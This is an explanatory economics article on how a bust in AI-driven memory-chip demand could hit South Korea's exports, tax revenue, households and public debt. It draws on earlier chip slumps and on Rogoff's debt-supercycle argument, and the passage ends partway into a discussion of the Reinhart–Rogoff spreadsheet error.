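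At November's rate, Korea would export about 756 billion dollars' worth of chips in a year, so a 10% price cut alone would reduce export revenue by 76 billion. That is close to the middle of the Bank's range, so its scenario seems to involve only a small fall in volumes. Rogoff presumably meant something worse than this when he spoke of a bubble bursting.

A harsher scenario in the Bank's November analysis combines delayed AI investment, tighter finance and a larger supply of Chinese memory chips. Memory prices are 15% below the central forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. Growth in 2028 is 2.1% instead of 3.0%, and after two years GDP is about 1.5% below the central forecast. 홍 adds that exports stay above a trillion dollars in 2027 and fall to about 900 billion in 2028, and that the Bank expects the long-term growth of AI to cushion the fall.

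The export figure shows the damage better than the growth rate does. Korea exported 1.05 trillion dollars of goods in the first 11 months of 2026 and is on course for about 1.17 trillion in the whole year. Exports of 900 billion in 2028 would be 23% below the 2026 total and 38% below 12 months of exports at November's pace. The economy in this scenario still grows by 2.1%, because most of the fall in exports comes from lower prices.

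In all of these cases the Bank describes AI investment as slower or delayed. A collapse that also reduced production would be much worse for GDP. If IT manufacturing made up 20% of the economy and its output fell by 20% while everything else grew by 2%, GDP would shrink by 2.4%. The rest of the economy would probably grow by less than 2% in such a year, so GDP might shrink by more.

Most other institutions have lower central forecasts than the Bank of Korea. The OECD expects growth of 3.1% in 2027, according to *Global banks split on Korea's 2027 growth outlook as doubts linger* (Lee, 2026). That forecast, like the IMF's, is lower than the Bank of Korea's pessimistic scenario. Private banks' forecasts range from Nomura's 2.9% to JPMorgan's 4.2%.

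These forecasters disagree mainly about how much of the boom will reach ordinary Koreans. Nomura expects consumption to grow only 1.5% in 2027, compared with the Bank's forecast of 2.4%, because of higher interest rates, weak share prices and a poor job market. JPMorgan expects chip profits to pay for more investment and government spending, which would help households. If Nomura is right, an AI bust would come when Korean consumers were already struggling.

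### What would soften the blow

Long-term contracts would delay part of the price fall. Suppose a chipmaker sells half its output under contracts that let the price vary between 80 and 120, and the market price falls from 100 to 50. The contracted half would sell for 80 and the rest for 50, so the average price would drop by 35% instead of 50%. But a bankrupt AI company can't honour its contract, and a chipmaker may agree to relax the terms for a healthy customer whose business it wants to keep.

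The chipmakers could survive several bad years on the cash they are saving from the boom. They would not have to borrow at high rates or sell factories cheaply, as indebted firms often do in a crisis. But they could still cut investment, since few managers would build another memory factory just after the price of memory had halved.

A weaker won would help exporters. When Korean companies earn fewer dollars, they have fewer to exchange for won, which tends to push the won down, often within days because traders anticipate it. If memory prices had been half as high in November, that month's exports would have brought in 123 trillion won at the 4 December exchange rate of about 1,323 won to the dollar, compared with an actual 161 trillion. At 1,550 won to the dollar, close to the rate in June, they would have brought in 144 trillion.

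Exporters would therefore recover more than half of their loss in won, and the government would collect more tax from them. Importers would pay for most of this, because November's imports would cost 113 trillion won instead of 97 trillion. A flexible exchange rate protects factories and jobs mainly by passing some of the loss on to people who buy petrol, food and other imported goods.

Korea is also unlikely to run short of foreign currency the way it did in the 1997 crisis. The Bank of Korea forecasts a current account surplus of 540 billion dollars in 2027, which means roughly that the country would earn that much more from abroad than it spends there. Even if memory chip prices were halved for the whole year, the surplus would still be about 200 billion dollars. At the end of 2024, Koreans also owned about 1.1 trillion dollars more in assets abroad than foreigners owned in Korea. But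 many of those assets are American shares, which would also lose value in an AI bust.

Most households would lose little directly because, as KDI found in November, the extra income from the boom has not clearly spread to them. They will have more to lose if the gains spread in 2027, as the Bank expects, or if the government uses the money for benefits that people come to rely on.

### Household debt and other dangers

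Many households would enter a downturn with large debts. Korean household debt was about 90% of GDP in 2025, higher than in most rich countries, and many of the loans have variable interest rates. The Bank of Korea raised its benchmark rate three times in the second half of 2026, to 3.25%, to contain inflation. If a household owes 300 million won and its loan rate rises by the same amount as the benchmark, those increases add 2.25 million won (about 1,700 dollars) to its annual interest.

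Xinhua's *S. Korea's semiconductor boom masks consumption slump amid rate hikes, stock rout* (2026), which summarises concern in the Korean press, reports that average interest payments per household reached a record in the third quarter while disposable income fell. The newspaper JoongAng Ilbo noted that the Bank of Korea might raise rates once or twice more in the first half of 2027, before households had seen much of the boom. The Bank would probably cut rates in a bust, but it might hesitate to do so quickly if the won fell sharply and made imports more expensive.

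Household debt is usually measured as a share of GDP, which can hide this problem during a chip boom. If household debt grew 3% in the year to the first half of 2026 while nominal GDP grew 21.9%, the ratio would have dropped from 90% to about 76%. Households would look much safer even though most of the new income went to chipmakers, and the ratio would jump back up if chip prices fell. Comparing debt with household income avoids this distortion.

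Bank lending would probably react last, over a year or two. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have enough cash that they pose no obvious danger to their lenders. The weaker borrowers are small suppliers, builders, shop owners and indebted families, who would fall behind on their loans only after losing orders, customers or jobs.

Once that happened, banks could spread the damage to people with no connection to chips. A bank with loans of 100 and capital of 10 loses a tenth of its capital if it has to write off loans worth 1. To restore the old ratio, it has to raise more capital or reduce its lending to 90, which means withdrawing 9 from borrowers who may be creditworthy. The extent of the damage would depend mostly on how many people lost their jobs, so the danger is much greater if chip production falls than if only prices do.

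Several of these shocks could coincide. In May the Bank warned that if the chip market and the conflict in the Middle East both worsened, the damage would exceed the sum of their separate effects, according to The Asia Business Daily. In August it estimated that a long stalemate in US-Iran talks would take 0.3 percentage points off growth in 2027, on top of the 0.4 points from slower AI investment. Korea would then pay more for oil while earning less from chips, and the weaker won that helped its exporters would make oil even more expensive.

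## How hard did earlier chip slumps hit Korea?

Excluding the 2008 global financial crisis, Korea has had three large memory-chip slumps since 2000, and its economy grew every year during all three. Chipmakers and the tax authorities suffered far more than most households. But in each slump, the fall in chip exports was worth only about 2% of GDP. If exports fell by the same percentages from their November 2026 level, the drop would be worth between 8% and 15% of GDP.

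### Why memory moves in cycles

A modern chip factory costs 15 to 25 billion dollars, according to *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) by AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. Samsung Electronics said in July 2026 that a new factory takes more than three years from groundbreaking to mass production, 郑 (2026) reports in *存储产业这次会打破“死亡循环”吗*. Chipmakers therefore choose their capacity long before they know what demand will be, and they tend to choose at the same time, when prices are high.

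Suppose customers want 100 units of memory, the makers can supply 95, and three of them each start building a factory that will add 10 units. Capacity will be 125 in three years. If demand grows 10% a year, it will reach 133 and memory will still be scarce. If demand grows 5% a year, it will reach only 116. The industry will then have about 8% too much capacity, and the price will collapse even though demand rose every year.

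Buyers add to the swings by stocking up. In 2000 computer makers expected a DRAM shortage in the second half of the year and bought early, according to Hyundai Research Institute's *Prospects for Korea's Semiconductor Industry* (2001). The price of a standard chip nearly doubled, from $4.7 in February to $9.2 in July. It then fell from September through the last quarter, which is usually the industry's best.

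Ordinary DRAM is also nearly the same whoever makes it, so customers can switch makers if they dislike the price. In *内存厂还会有周期吗？*, the columnist 北京汉·索罗 (2026) reports that Micron's chief executive recalled large customers forcing the price of an 8-gigabyte module down from about 30 dollars to about 10 in the 2023 slump. Micron's annual revenue halved to 15.5 billion dollars, and it sold its chips for less than they cost to make.

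Korea's chip exports fluctuate more than its neighbours' because about two thirds of them are memory chips. The Bank of Korea found that the value of Korea's chip exports had been 1.9 times as volatile as Taiwan's and 2.7 times as volatile as Japan's over the previous decade, according to KED Global's *S.Korean chips' heavy reliance on China, US poses risk to national economy* (2023).

Upturns in the world chip market have lasted about 39 months on average and downturns about 12, according to a column published by UNIST, a Korean science university. World sales began to recover in the spring of 2023, so the present upturn is already longer than average. Cycles vary too much to predict from the average when it will end.

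### The slumps of 2001, 2018–2019 and 2022–2023

| | 2001 | 2018–2019 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chip exports | $26bn to about $14bn (−45%) | $126.7bn to $93.9bn (−25.9%) | $129bn to about $99bn (−24%) |
| That fall as a share of GDP | about 2% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Price of standard DRAM | roughly −90% | −66% | −65% |
| GDP growth before and during | 9.1%, then 4.9% | 2.9%, then about 2% | 4.3% in 2021, 2.6% in 2022, 1.4% in 2023 |
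| Samsung Electronics' operating profit | 7.4tn won to 2.3tn | 58.9tn won to 27.8tn | 43.4tn won to 6.6tn |
| SK hynix's operating result | loss of 1.3tn won | profit of 20.8tn won to 2.7tn | profit of 6.8tn won to a loss of 7.7tn |
| Chip exports back above the old peak | 2004 | 2021 | 2024 |

The Register (2001) gives the export figure for 2000. The 2001 total can be calculated from ministry data in Wang and Sauve's *South Korea*, which show that DRAM exports fell 58% to 4.4 billion dollars and made up 31% of all chip exports. The 2019 figures come from Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Export Share Drops to 10% Range*. The 2023 figures can be calculated from the 2024 rebound, when chip exports rose 43.9% to a record 141.9 billion dollars, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's exports rise 8.2% in 2024 to new annual record* (2025).

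The dot-com bust nearly destroyed Hynix (now SK hynix), one of the two Korean chipmakers. Its revenue fell 55% in 2001, and it needed its creditors to restructure its debts. In March 2002 the company announced that it had been profitable since January (SK hynix, 2002). Chip prices fell again that year, and it did not make an annual profit until 2004.

The 2018–2019 slump is the closest precedent for the one Rogoff expects, because it began in data centres. Chiemsisoulath, an economist at AMRO, traces it to a boom in data-centre building followed by a cut in spending on IT equipment. The customers were healthy companies that had bought enough servers for the time being. Even so, the price of standard DRAM fell by two thirds, and Korea's chip exports shrank for 14 months in a row.

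The trade ministry blamed the 2019 fall in chip exports on lower prices rather than smaller volumes, according to CGTN's *S. Korea exports see double-digit fall for 1st time in 10 years* (2020). The next slump followed the pandemic, when people who had already bought computers and phones stopped buying more. This time chipmakers also cut production. Chip output in February 2023 was down 41.8%, close to the 42.3% fall of July 2001, according to KDI figures in Daum's *Korea's chip collapse as bad as in 2008 and 2001*.

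KDI estimated in 2023 that a 10% drop in the volume of chip exports would lower GDP by 0.78%, while a 20% drop in chip prices would lower it by only 0.15%, according to Asia Business Daily's *KDI "Semiconductor Market Bottom in Q2~Q3, GDP May Drop 1%"*. If both happened together, private consumption would fall by 0.60%. GDP growth slowed more in 2023 than in 2019, as these estimates would suggest, but the comparison is rough because the trade war between the United States and China also hurt Korea in 2019, and high interest rates hurt it in 2023.

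### The tax shortfall of 2023

The slump did its most lasting damage to the budget. The government had planned on 400.5 trillion won of tax revenue in 2023 but collected 344.1 trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Economy and Finance Announces 2023 Fiscal Year National Tax Revenue*. The 56.4 trillion won shortfall, 14% of the planned amount, was the largest Korea had ever recorded.

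Corporate tax accounted for 24.6 trillion won of the tax shortfall, or 44%. Im (2024) reports in *Korea sees 50 trillion won tax shortfall* that operating profit at listed companies had fallen 70.4%, and that chips were a main cause. Much of the rest of the shortfall had little to do with chips. Falling property prices and fewer property sales cut capital gains tax revenue by 14.7 trillion won compared with 2022, and weaker imports cut value-added tax revenue by 7.9 trillion.

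The opposition blamed the shortfall on tax cuts, while the finance minister, Choo Kyung-ho, blamed the economy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Choo Kyung-ho* (2023). The minister was mostly right about corporate tax. The top rate fell from 25% to 24%, and applying that cut to all budgeted corporate tax revenue would explain only about 4 trillion won of the shortfall. The forecasters also misread the boom. After revenue beat their estimates by 21.7% in 2021 and 15.3% in 2022, they assumed it would rise a little further, even though chip profits and property sales had inflated it.

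The government filled the gap in tax revenue without issuing extra bonds. In September 2023 it announced that it would use about 4 trillion won left over from earlier years and about 24 trillion from public funds, chiefly the foreign exchange stabilisation fund (Asia Business Daily, *This Year's Tax Revenue Shortfall Hits Record 59 Trillion Won*, 2023). This fund buys and sells dollars to steady the won. The fund had spare won partly because the authorities had sold a net 46 billion dollars in 2022 to support the currency (IMF, *Republic of Korea 2023 Article IV Consultation*, 2023).

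Local governments and education offices absorbed another large part of the shortfall. By law they receive a fixed share of most national taxes, so their grants fell by 18.6 trillion won, and they drew on their own reserves. Ministries also left 10.8 trillion won of their budgets unspent, which the finance ministry called normal. These four amounts total about 57 trillion won, roughly equal to the shortfall.

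The government also ran short of cash during the year. By August it had borrowed 100.8 trillion won from the Bank of Korea, the most since records began in 2010, according to The Korea Times (2023). That total counts each short loan separately, so money borrowed, repaid and borrowed again is counted twice. The government never owed more than its 50 trillion won limit at any one time and had repaid everything, at a cost of 114 billion won in interest.

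The IMF approved of maintaining most of the planned spending because cutting it would have deepened the slowdown. But spending savings leaves a government as much poorer as borrowing the same amount would, and it can spend those savings only once. The stabilisation fund shrank from 205.1 trillion won in 2024 to 140.3 trillion in 2025, according to The Edge Malaysia (2025).

A chip slump can hurt government finances most after chipmakers have recovered, because corporate tax lags behind profits. Tax revenue fell again in 2024, to 336.5 trillion won, 30.8 trillion below the budget, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's tax revenue falls $5.2 bil. won in 2024* (2025). Chip exports set a record that year. Samsung Electronics, whose Korean operations had lost money in 2023, paid no corporate tax in 2024, and total corporate tax came to 62.5 trillion won, 40% less than in 2022.

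### Why the economy held up in 2001

Chips made up 15.1% of Korea's exports in 2000, and the rest of the economy was large enough to keep growing without them. Part of the loss also fell on foreign suppliers. Chipmakers cut equipment spending by 42% in 2001 (Addison, *Korea puts the worst behind; hopes for an early spring*), and much of that equipment came from abroad. Hyundai Research Institute (2001) observed that capital goods imports were falling along with exports. It worried about the later effect on Korean industry, but in the short run lower imports offset some of the lost exports in GDP.

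A weaker won also helped. A dollar bought about 1,290 won on average in 2001, compared with 1,130 the year before, so exporters received 14% more won per dollar. The Bank of Korea cut its interest rate from 5.25% to 4%, and households borrowed and spent freely, many of them on new credit cards. Some of that growth came from spending that would otherwise have happened in later years. The credit-card boom collapsed in 2003, leaving more than 3.5 million Koreans behind on their debts, and consumption fell.

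A weaker won would still help in a new slump, and chipmakers would still import less machinery. Few people would lose their jobs directly, because the chip industry provides only 2.1 jobs per billion won of demand, compared with 10.1 for the average industry, according to KDI. Today's chipmakers are also much stronger than Hynix was.

But chips are now a larger part of Korea's economy than they were in earlier slumps. They bring in more than half of export earnings, and the industry that includes them is about a fifth of GDP. In August 2026 a KDI researcher attributed more than half of the year's forecast growth to chips, Money Today reports. At their current share, the volume effect KDI calculated in 2023 would be more than two and a half times as large.

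Another borrowing boom is also unlikely, because household debt had risen from little more than half of GDP in 2001 to about 90% in 2025, and the Bank of Korea would start cutting interest rates from 3.25%. Korea could still avoid a recession if chip prices fell but output did not, as in 2019. But if chipmakers cut output as sharply as they did in early 2023, the rest of the economy would have to grow extraordinarily fast to make up for it.

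### Finland after Nokia

Korea's own slumps don't show what happens when an industry this large goes into lasting decline, but Finland's experience with Nokia partly does. Nokia, once the world's largest maker of mobile phones, produced a quarter of Finland's growth from 1998 to 2007, nearly a fifth of its exports and as much as 23% of its corporate tax, according to estimates from ETLA, a Finnish economic research institute, cited in Business Standard's *Nokia's decline hits Finnish economy*. Yet it employed only about 1% of Finnish workers in 2008, according to MacSurfer's *How Nokia's Lumia hopes carry the weight of a nation*. Korea's chipmakers similarly make large profits but provide few jobs.

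Finland's GDP fell by more than 8% in 2009. ETLA attributed nearly a third of that, about 2.7 percentage points, to Nokia, whose share of GDP had never been much above 4%. The rest came mainly from the global financial crisis, which also hit Finland's other exporters.

Finland then failed to recover for a decade. The political economist Schwartz notes in *Finland* that income per person was lower in 2019 than in 2008. He blames this partly on the euro area's slow response to its debt crisis and the austerity that followed, and just as much on dependence on Nokia. ETLA found, more hopefully, that software and IT services largely filled the gap Nokia left. Both can be true, because engineers who leave a failing company may start new ones, but this takes years and the economy does not regain the growth it missed in the meantime.

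Korea would resemble Finland if a rival such as CXMT took over the memory market, as Apple and phones running Google's Android permanently took Nokia's customers. In an AI bust, demand would more likely fall sharply and then recover, as in 2001, with Samsung Electronics and SK hynix still leading the industry. Korea also has its own currency to absorb the shock, which Finland did not. But chips and related electronics make up about five times as large a share of Korea's GDP as Nokia did of Finland's at its peak.

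### Has AI made the cycle milder?

In 2024 the Bank of Korea compared the AI boom with the cloud-computing boom that began in 2016, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Market to Rise Until First Half of Next Year*. That boom ended in the slump of 2018–2019. But by July 2026 the Bank thought the upturn differed fundamentally from earlier short cycles, Financial News (2026) reports.

Long contracts are the best evidence that the memory business has changed. By October 2026, memory makers had committed up to 70% of their capacity under agreements of three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Samsung Electronics had signed five large data-centre customers by July and was close to signing five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*).

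The contract terms are stricter than a promise to buy. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, writes that the parties reset prices every year or half-year, often with a minimum price. Samsung's contracts include advance payments, and it had received about a quarter of them. Micron's require customers to pay even if they do not take the chips. Bank of America expects such contracts to make memory prices permanently less volatile.

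北京汉·索罗 concluded from past figures that Micron would have stayed profitable in 2023 if contracts had protected half of its revenue. The arithmetic is plausible. If half of Micron's revenue had stayed at its 2022 level while the other half fell by 50%, total revenue would have fallen by a quarter instead of a half.

But contracts that protect a chipmaker from losses can still let its income fall sharply. Micron told investors that even at the floor prices, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would be higher than at the peak of any earlier cycle, according to 郑. The earlier record was about 61%, and in mid-2026 the margin was 84.6%. At 84.6%, a chip that sells for 100 costs 15.4 to make. The margin would drop to 61% if the price fell to about 39. A floor just above the old record would permit a price cut of around 60%, close to the falls of 2019 and 2023. If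 the Korean companies' floors are similar, the government could lose most of its extra tax revenue even while their shareholders avoid losses.

The floors also depend on customers being able to pay. Fourteen of Micron's contracts commit customers to buy at least 100 billion dollars of memory, and Micron holds 18 billion dollars in cash deposits. Solar panel makers signed similar contracts in the late 2000s, when polysilicon, their main raw material, was scarce. The price of polysilicon then fell by more than 90%, and many buyers renegotiated or stopped paying. In 2016 an American court ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay one supplier, Hemlock, 793 million dollars. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

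Contracts should protect sellers well if the slump comes from too many new factories, because buyers could still afford to honour them. They would offer less protection in an AI bust, because the weakest buyers would fail just as the market price collapsed.

HBM has a similar weakness. It takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data, which is why the switch to HBM has cut the supply of ordinary memory so sharply. The newest generation, HBM4, also includes a part designed for the individual customer, which makes it hard to change suppliers. In a boom, both features support prices. But if AI orders collapsed and a maker with 30% of its silicon in HBM moved half of that back to ordinary DRAM, its ordinary DRAM output would rise by about a fifth while prices were already falling.

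## Why does Rogoff tie the danger to public debt?

Rogoff ties the danger to public debt because a bust cuts tax revenue just when a government needs to spend more, and he doubts that governments can borrow the difference as cheaply as they did in the 2010s. He thinks that decade's very low interest rates were a temporary effect of debt crises. There is good evidence that countries with low debt recover better from financial crises. Rogoff also doubts that AI can rescue indebted governments, because he thinks it will raise interest rates as fast as it raises growth, but this is less certain.

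### Two explanations for low interest rates

Secular stagnation is the view that weak demand and ageing keep growth and real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) low for decades. The American economist Alvin Hansen proposed it in the late 1930s. He reasoned that a slowly growing population needs fewer new houses, that older people mostly want services, which take little investment, and that no new industry was as large as railways or cars had been. The post-war boom proved him wrong. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013, when the American economy was still weak after five years of interest rates near zero.

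If Summers was right, governments could borrow cheaply for a generation, and their borrowing would help the economy by putting idle savings to use.

In *Debt Supercycle versus Secular Stagnation*, a paper with the same title as the Seoul lecture, Rogoff (2024) instead blames a debt supercycle. He means a series of debt crises that began in Japan and the rest of Asia in the 1990s, reached the United States in 2008 and Europe in 2010, and has now come to China. After each crash, lenders and borrowers take years to settle who bears the losses. Families whose homes have lost value spend less, weak banks refuse loans to small firms, and large firms hoard cash. Interest rates fall because few people want to borrow, then recover once the debts are settled.

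The best evidence for this is how suddenly rates fell. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds, a good measure of the real interest rate, dropped by almost 3.5 percentage points between June 2007 and November 2012. Ageing and innovation change far too slowly to explain that drop. The slow recovery was also typical of severe financial crises. According to Rogoff's slides for the paper, such crises, including Korea's in 1997, cut income per person by 9.3% on average and raised unemployment for almost five years.

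Rogoff only sketches how one crisis led to the next. His account is fairly convincing for China, because its government fought the 2008 crisis by encouraging the building of homes and infrastructure, and the country ended up with too much of both. The paper accepts that ageing lowered interest rates somewhat, but concludes that the crises mattered at least as much.

Alfaro, in *Debt Supercycle vs. Secular Stagnation*, her comments on the paper at a conference in Singapore in May 2024, set out why the dispute matters for policy:

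| | Secular stagnation | Debt supercycle |
|---|---|---|
| Low real interest rates | continue indefinitely | end when the debts are settled |
| Danger for central banks | they cannot cut rates far below zero | they keep rates too low and cause inflation |
| Government borrowing | supports demand and stays affordable | can become unaffordable |

### Seven centuries of interest rates

In *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) studied long-term real interest rates in eight countries over seven centuries, because a few decades of data cannot show whether a fall in rates is permanent. They found that rates had fallen gradually since the Renaissance and tended to return to that trend after a shock. For example, if a tenth of the remaining gap between a rate and its trend closes each year, half of the original gap is gone after about seven years.

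The long-run trend in real interest rates falls by only about 0.016 percentage points a year, according to *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. At that pace, the 3.5-point fall after 2007 would have taken more than 200 years. This suggests that the near-zero rates of the 2010s were unusual and would not last.

The same evidence is a poor guide to how high rates will go. The downward trend does not appear in the last 150 years of data. Alfaro fitted a straight line to the figures since 1500 and found that the real rate should now be about 1%. That is slightly below the actual rate in 2024, so a return to trend would have meant a small fall. Rates were also typically more than two percentage points from her line and stayed above or below it for years at a time. Alfaro expected another build-up of debt to push rates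 well above the trend. She suggested that the next bubble might be in government borrowing, and named climate change and AI as possible causes.

Interest rates have not gone back to zero. In October 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded more than 5.3%, at least 1.6 percentage points above inflation over the previous year. Rogoff said in August that he had been right about secular stagnation, according to the Hoover Institution's *Real Interest Rates And Fiscal Prudence* (2026).

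Rogoff's forecast has been more accurate than Summers's, but that does not prove his explanation. Inflation after the pandemic and heavy government borrowing could have raised rates whether or not the debts of 2008 had been settled. Rogoff himself lists record debt, defence spending, the shift to clean energy and the cost of caring for very old people as reasons for higher rates. Whether rates stay high matters more to a finance minister than why they rose.

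### What an extra point of interest costs

Economists describe the path of public debt with a short equation:

change in debt ratio = (r − g) × d − p

- *d* is government debt as a share of GDP.
- *r* is the average interest rate the government pays.
- *g* is the growth rate of GDP. Both *r* and *g* must include inflation, or both must exclude it.
- *p* is the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP.

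Interest adds to the debt, while economic growth reduces it relative to GDP. If the interest rate (*r*) is 3%, the growth rate (*g*) is 4% and debt is 50% of GDP, the government can run a primary deficit of 0.5% of GDP every year without raising the debt ratio. If *r* rises to 5%, it needs a primary surplus of 0.5% of GDP to keep the ratio steady.

The Korean government's plan projects debt of 1,734 trillion won, or 49% of GDP, in 2030. 정 puts American government debt at 126.8% of GDP. The same rise in interest rates costs the United States more than two and a half times as much relative to its economy:

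| | Korea, projected for 2030 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 49% of GDP | 126.8% of GDP |
| Yearly cost of one extra point of interest | 0.49% of GDP | 1.27% of GDP |
| Primary balance that keeps the ratio steady if *r* is one point below *g* | deficit of 0.49% | deficit of 1.27% |
| The same if *r* is one point above *g* | surplus of 0.49% | surplus of 1.27% |

The extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost Korea about 17 trillion won a year. The cost would rise gradually, because the government keeps paying the old rate on each bond until it replaces it. If it replaced a tenth of its debt each year, the cost would be less than 2 trillion won in the first year and would reach 17 trillion in the tenth. A government can therefore borrow too much for several years before the problem is apparent in its interest bill.

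### Would faster growth from AI pay the debt?

Many people hope that AI will make economies grow fast enough for governments to afford their debts easily. Rogoff told his audience in Seoul that, in economic models, faster productivity growth also raises real interest rates. According to 정, he said that governments with debts well above 100% of GDP would therefore pay as much in extra interest as they gained in extra tax revenue.

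The argument rests on a formula from the standard model of economic growth:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. Impatience is measured by ρ (rho), the return people want for waiting even if their income stays the same, while θ (theta) measures how much they dislike being poorer in some years than in others. People who expect to be much richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now. They save less and borrow more, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

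The value of θ decides whether growth helps a government in debt. The table shows what happens if impatience is 1% and growth rises from 1% to 2%:

| θ | Real interest rate | Change in *r* − *g* | Yearly effect at Korea's 49% | Yearly effect at America's 126.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% to 2% | −0.5 points | saves 0.25% of GDP | saves 0.63% of GDP |
| 1 | 2% to 3% | none | none | none |
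| 2 | 3% to 5% | +1 point | costs 0.49% of GDP | costs 1.27% of GDP |

Economists commonly assume a value of one or two, which supports Rogoff. But the table leaves out the primary balance. If a government collects a fifth of GDP in tax and sticks to its old spending plans, an extra percentage point of annual growth brings in another 0.2% of GDP in the first year, about 0.4% in the second, and so on. The gain would exceed even the full extra interest after three years at Korea's level of debt and after seven at America's. Growth fails to help only if spending rises with it, which is likely because public-sector pay and many pensions follow wages.

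The formula can also fail for other reasons. If most of the gains from AI go to rich people who save them, or if workers save more because they fear losing their jobs, interest rates may rise little or even fall. A single jump in productivity raises rates only while people expect more growth to come. The formula describes a closed economy, but Korea's savers can invest abroad and its government can borrow from foreigners. If AI raises growth mainly in the United States, Korea could face higher interest rates without the growth. If Korea grows faster than everyone else, its rates need not rise as much as its income.

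Rogoff's own historical research fits poorly with his claim. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2021* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, found that productivity and population did not look promising as explanations for interest rates over the centuries. Before the Second World War, faster growth tended to go with lower rates. In the 2024 paper, the three researchers acknowledge this but still rely on the theory that growth raises rates, because almost every model predicts it. In a VoxEU column, they concluded more carefully that a rise in rates does far more harm to indebted countries when growth does not also speed up.

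In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Rogoff said he expects AI to raise interest rates because it needs huge amounts of energy, and because companies would invest even more if machines replaced workers and made capital more valuable. He also thinks debt crises are political. "Nobody ever defaulted or had high inflation because of arithmetic", he said, meaning that governments usually know how to pay but cannot agree on who should.

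An AI bust would probably lower interest rates at first, because data-centre builders would borrow less and frightened investors would buy government bonds. Korea would face both a bust and expensive borrowing only if something else kept rates up, such as inflation, other governments' deficits or doubts about Korea itself.

### Do countries with low debt cope better?

Rogoff claims that low public debt helps countries cope with crises. The economists Christina and David Romer researched this claim in *Why Some Times Are Different* by studying what happened after financial crises in 24 advanced economies between 1967 and 2012.

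They graded each country's financial distress every half-year, using OECD reports from the time, because historians who know how an episode ended may call only the worst ones crises. They then estimated how far GDP fell below its expected path over the following years, and whether the fall depended on the ratio of debt to GDP before the distress and on whether the central bank's interest rate was then high enough to cut.

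A crisis lowered output by less than 1% in countries with low debt and room to cut interest rates, but by almost 10% in countries with neither. Countries with more room used it, particularly to spend more or cut taxes, and their financial troubles ended sooner. NBER's *In a Financial Crisis, Room to Maneuver Is Worth a Lot* contrasts Norway, which recovered quickly from a banking crisis in the early 1990s, with Japan, which stagnated for a decade. Norway also had oil income, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the result.

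High-debt countries did less partly because lenders would no longer fund them on affordable terms. But in *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises*, a study of OECD countries from 1980 to 2017, Romer and Romer (2019) found at least as many cases in which governments chose austerity even though they could still borrow. They concluded that governments should keep debt low in normal times as insurance, but should not let the debt ratio needlessly stop them from spending in a crisis. The Korean headlines about Rogoff included only the advice to keep debt low.

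Korea's history fits both points. Its government owed little more than a tenth of GDP when the 1997 crisis struck, so it could afford to borrow heavily to rescue the banks. The IMF still demanded a tight budget at first, but relaxed the demand in 1998 as the recession deepened. GDP fell by about 5% that year and grew by more than 11% in 1999.

The research may overstate how much low debt helps. Many of the high-debt countries that suffered after 2008 used the euro, so they could not cut their own interest rates or let their currency fall. Governments with low debt may also be better run. And a fall in chip prices need not cause a financial crisis, so the Romers' estimates are not forecasts for Korea. They are still encouraging, because Korea has room to cut its central-bank rate of 3.25% and, with moderate debt, to borrow more.

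### Blanchard's case for relaxing about debt

Olivier Blanchard, who like Rogoff was once the IMF's chief economist, argued in a 2019 lecture that public debt may cost much less than people think. His main point, which follows from the debt equation, was that if *r* stays below *g*, a government can borrow once, never raise taxes to repay it, and still have the debt shrink as a share of GDP. If *r* were one percentage point below *g*, an extra debt of 10% of GDP would fall to about 9% after ten years and 6% after fifty. Blanchard showed that *r* had usually been below *g* in the United States since 1950, with ten-year bonds paying an average of 5.6% and GDP in current dollars growing by an average of 6.3% a year.

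His argument depends on the gap between the interest rate (*r*) and the economic growth rate (*g*), so higher interest rates alone do not refute it. He wanted a more careful discussion of what debt costs and did not recommend unlimited borrowing.

In his 2024 paper, Rogoff responds by citing studies which found that growth had often exceeded interest rates just before debt crises, and that such years became less common as countries' debts grew. The gap between growth and interest rates was also partly artificial. American debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974. The economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball calculated that it would have fallen only to 74% without unexpected inflation and rules that held interest rates down, though many textbooks attribute the decline to growth. Savers paid for much of the reduction because inflation eroded the value of their bonds.

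In Korea's boom, the numbers favour Blanchard spectacularly. GDP in current prices grew 21.9% in the year to the first half of 2026. With growth like that, an interest rate of 3.5% and a balanced primary budget, debt of 49% of GDP would drop to about 42% in a single year. (When growth is this fast, the simple equation is too rough, so this figure uses the exact ratio.)

But chip prices produced most of that growth and could reverse it. If memory prices halved and GDP fell by 15%, the existing debt would rise to about 60% of GDP, even before the government lost tax revenue or spent money on a rescue. Growth would collapse when the government most needed to borrow. The average gap between growth and interest rates is a poor measure of that danger, so Rogoff's caution is more persuasive for Korea than for a country with steadier income.

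### The spreadsheet error

Rogoff's critics often bring up a mistake in his earlier work on debt. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), he and Carmen Reinhart grouped the years since 1946 in 20 advanced economies by level of public debt. They reported average growth of 2.8% when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper in support of spending cuts.

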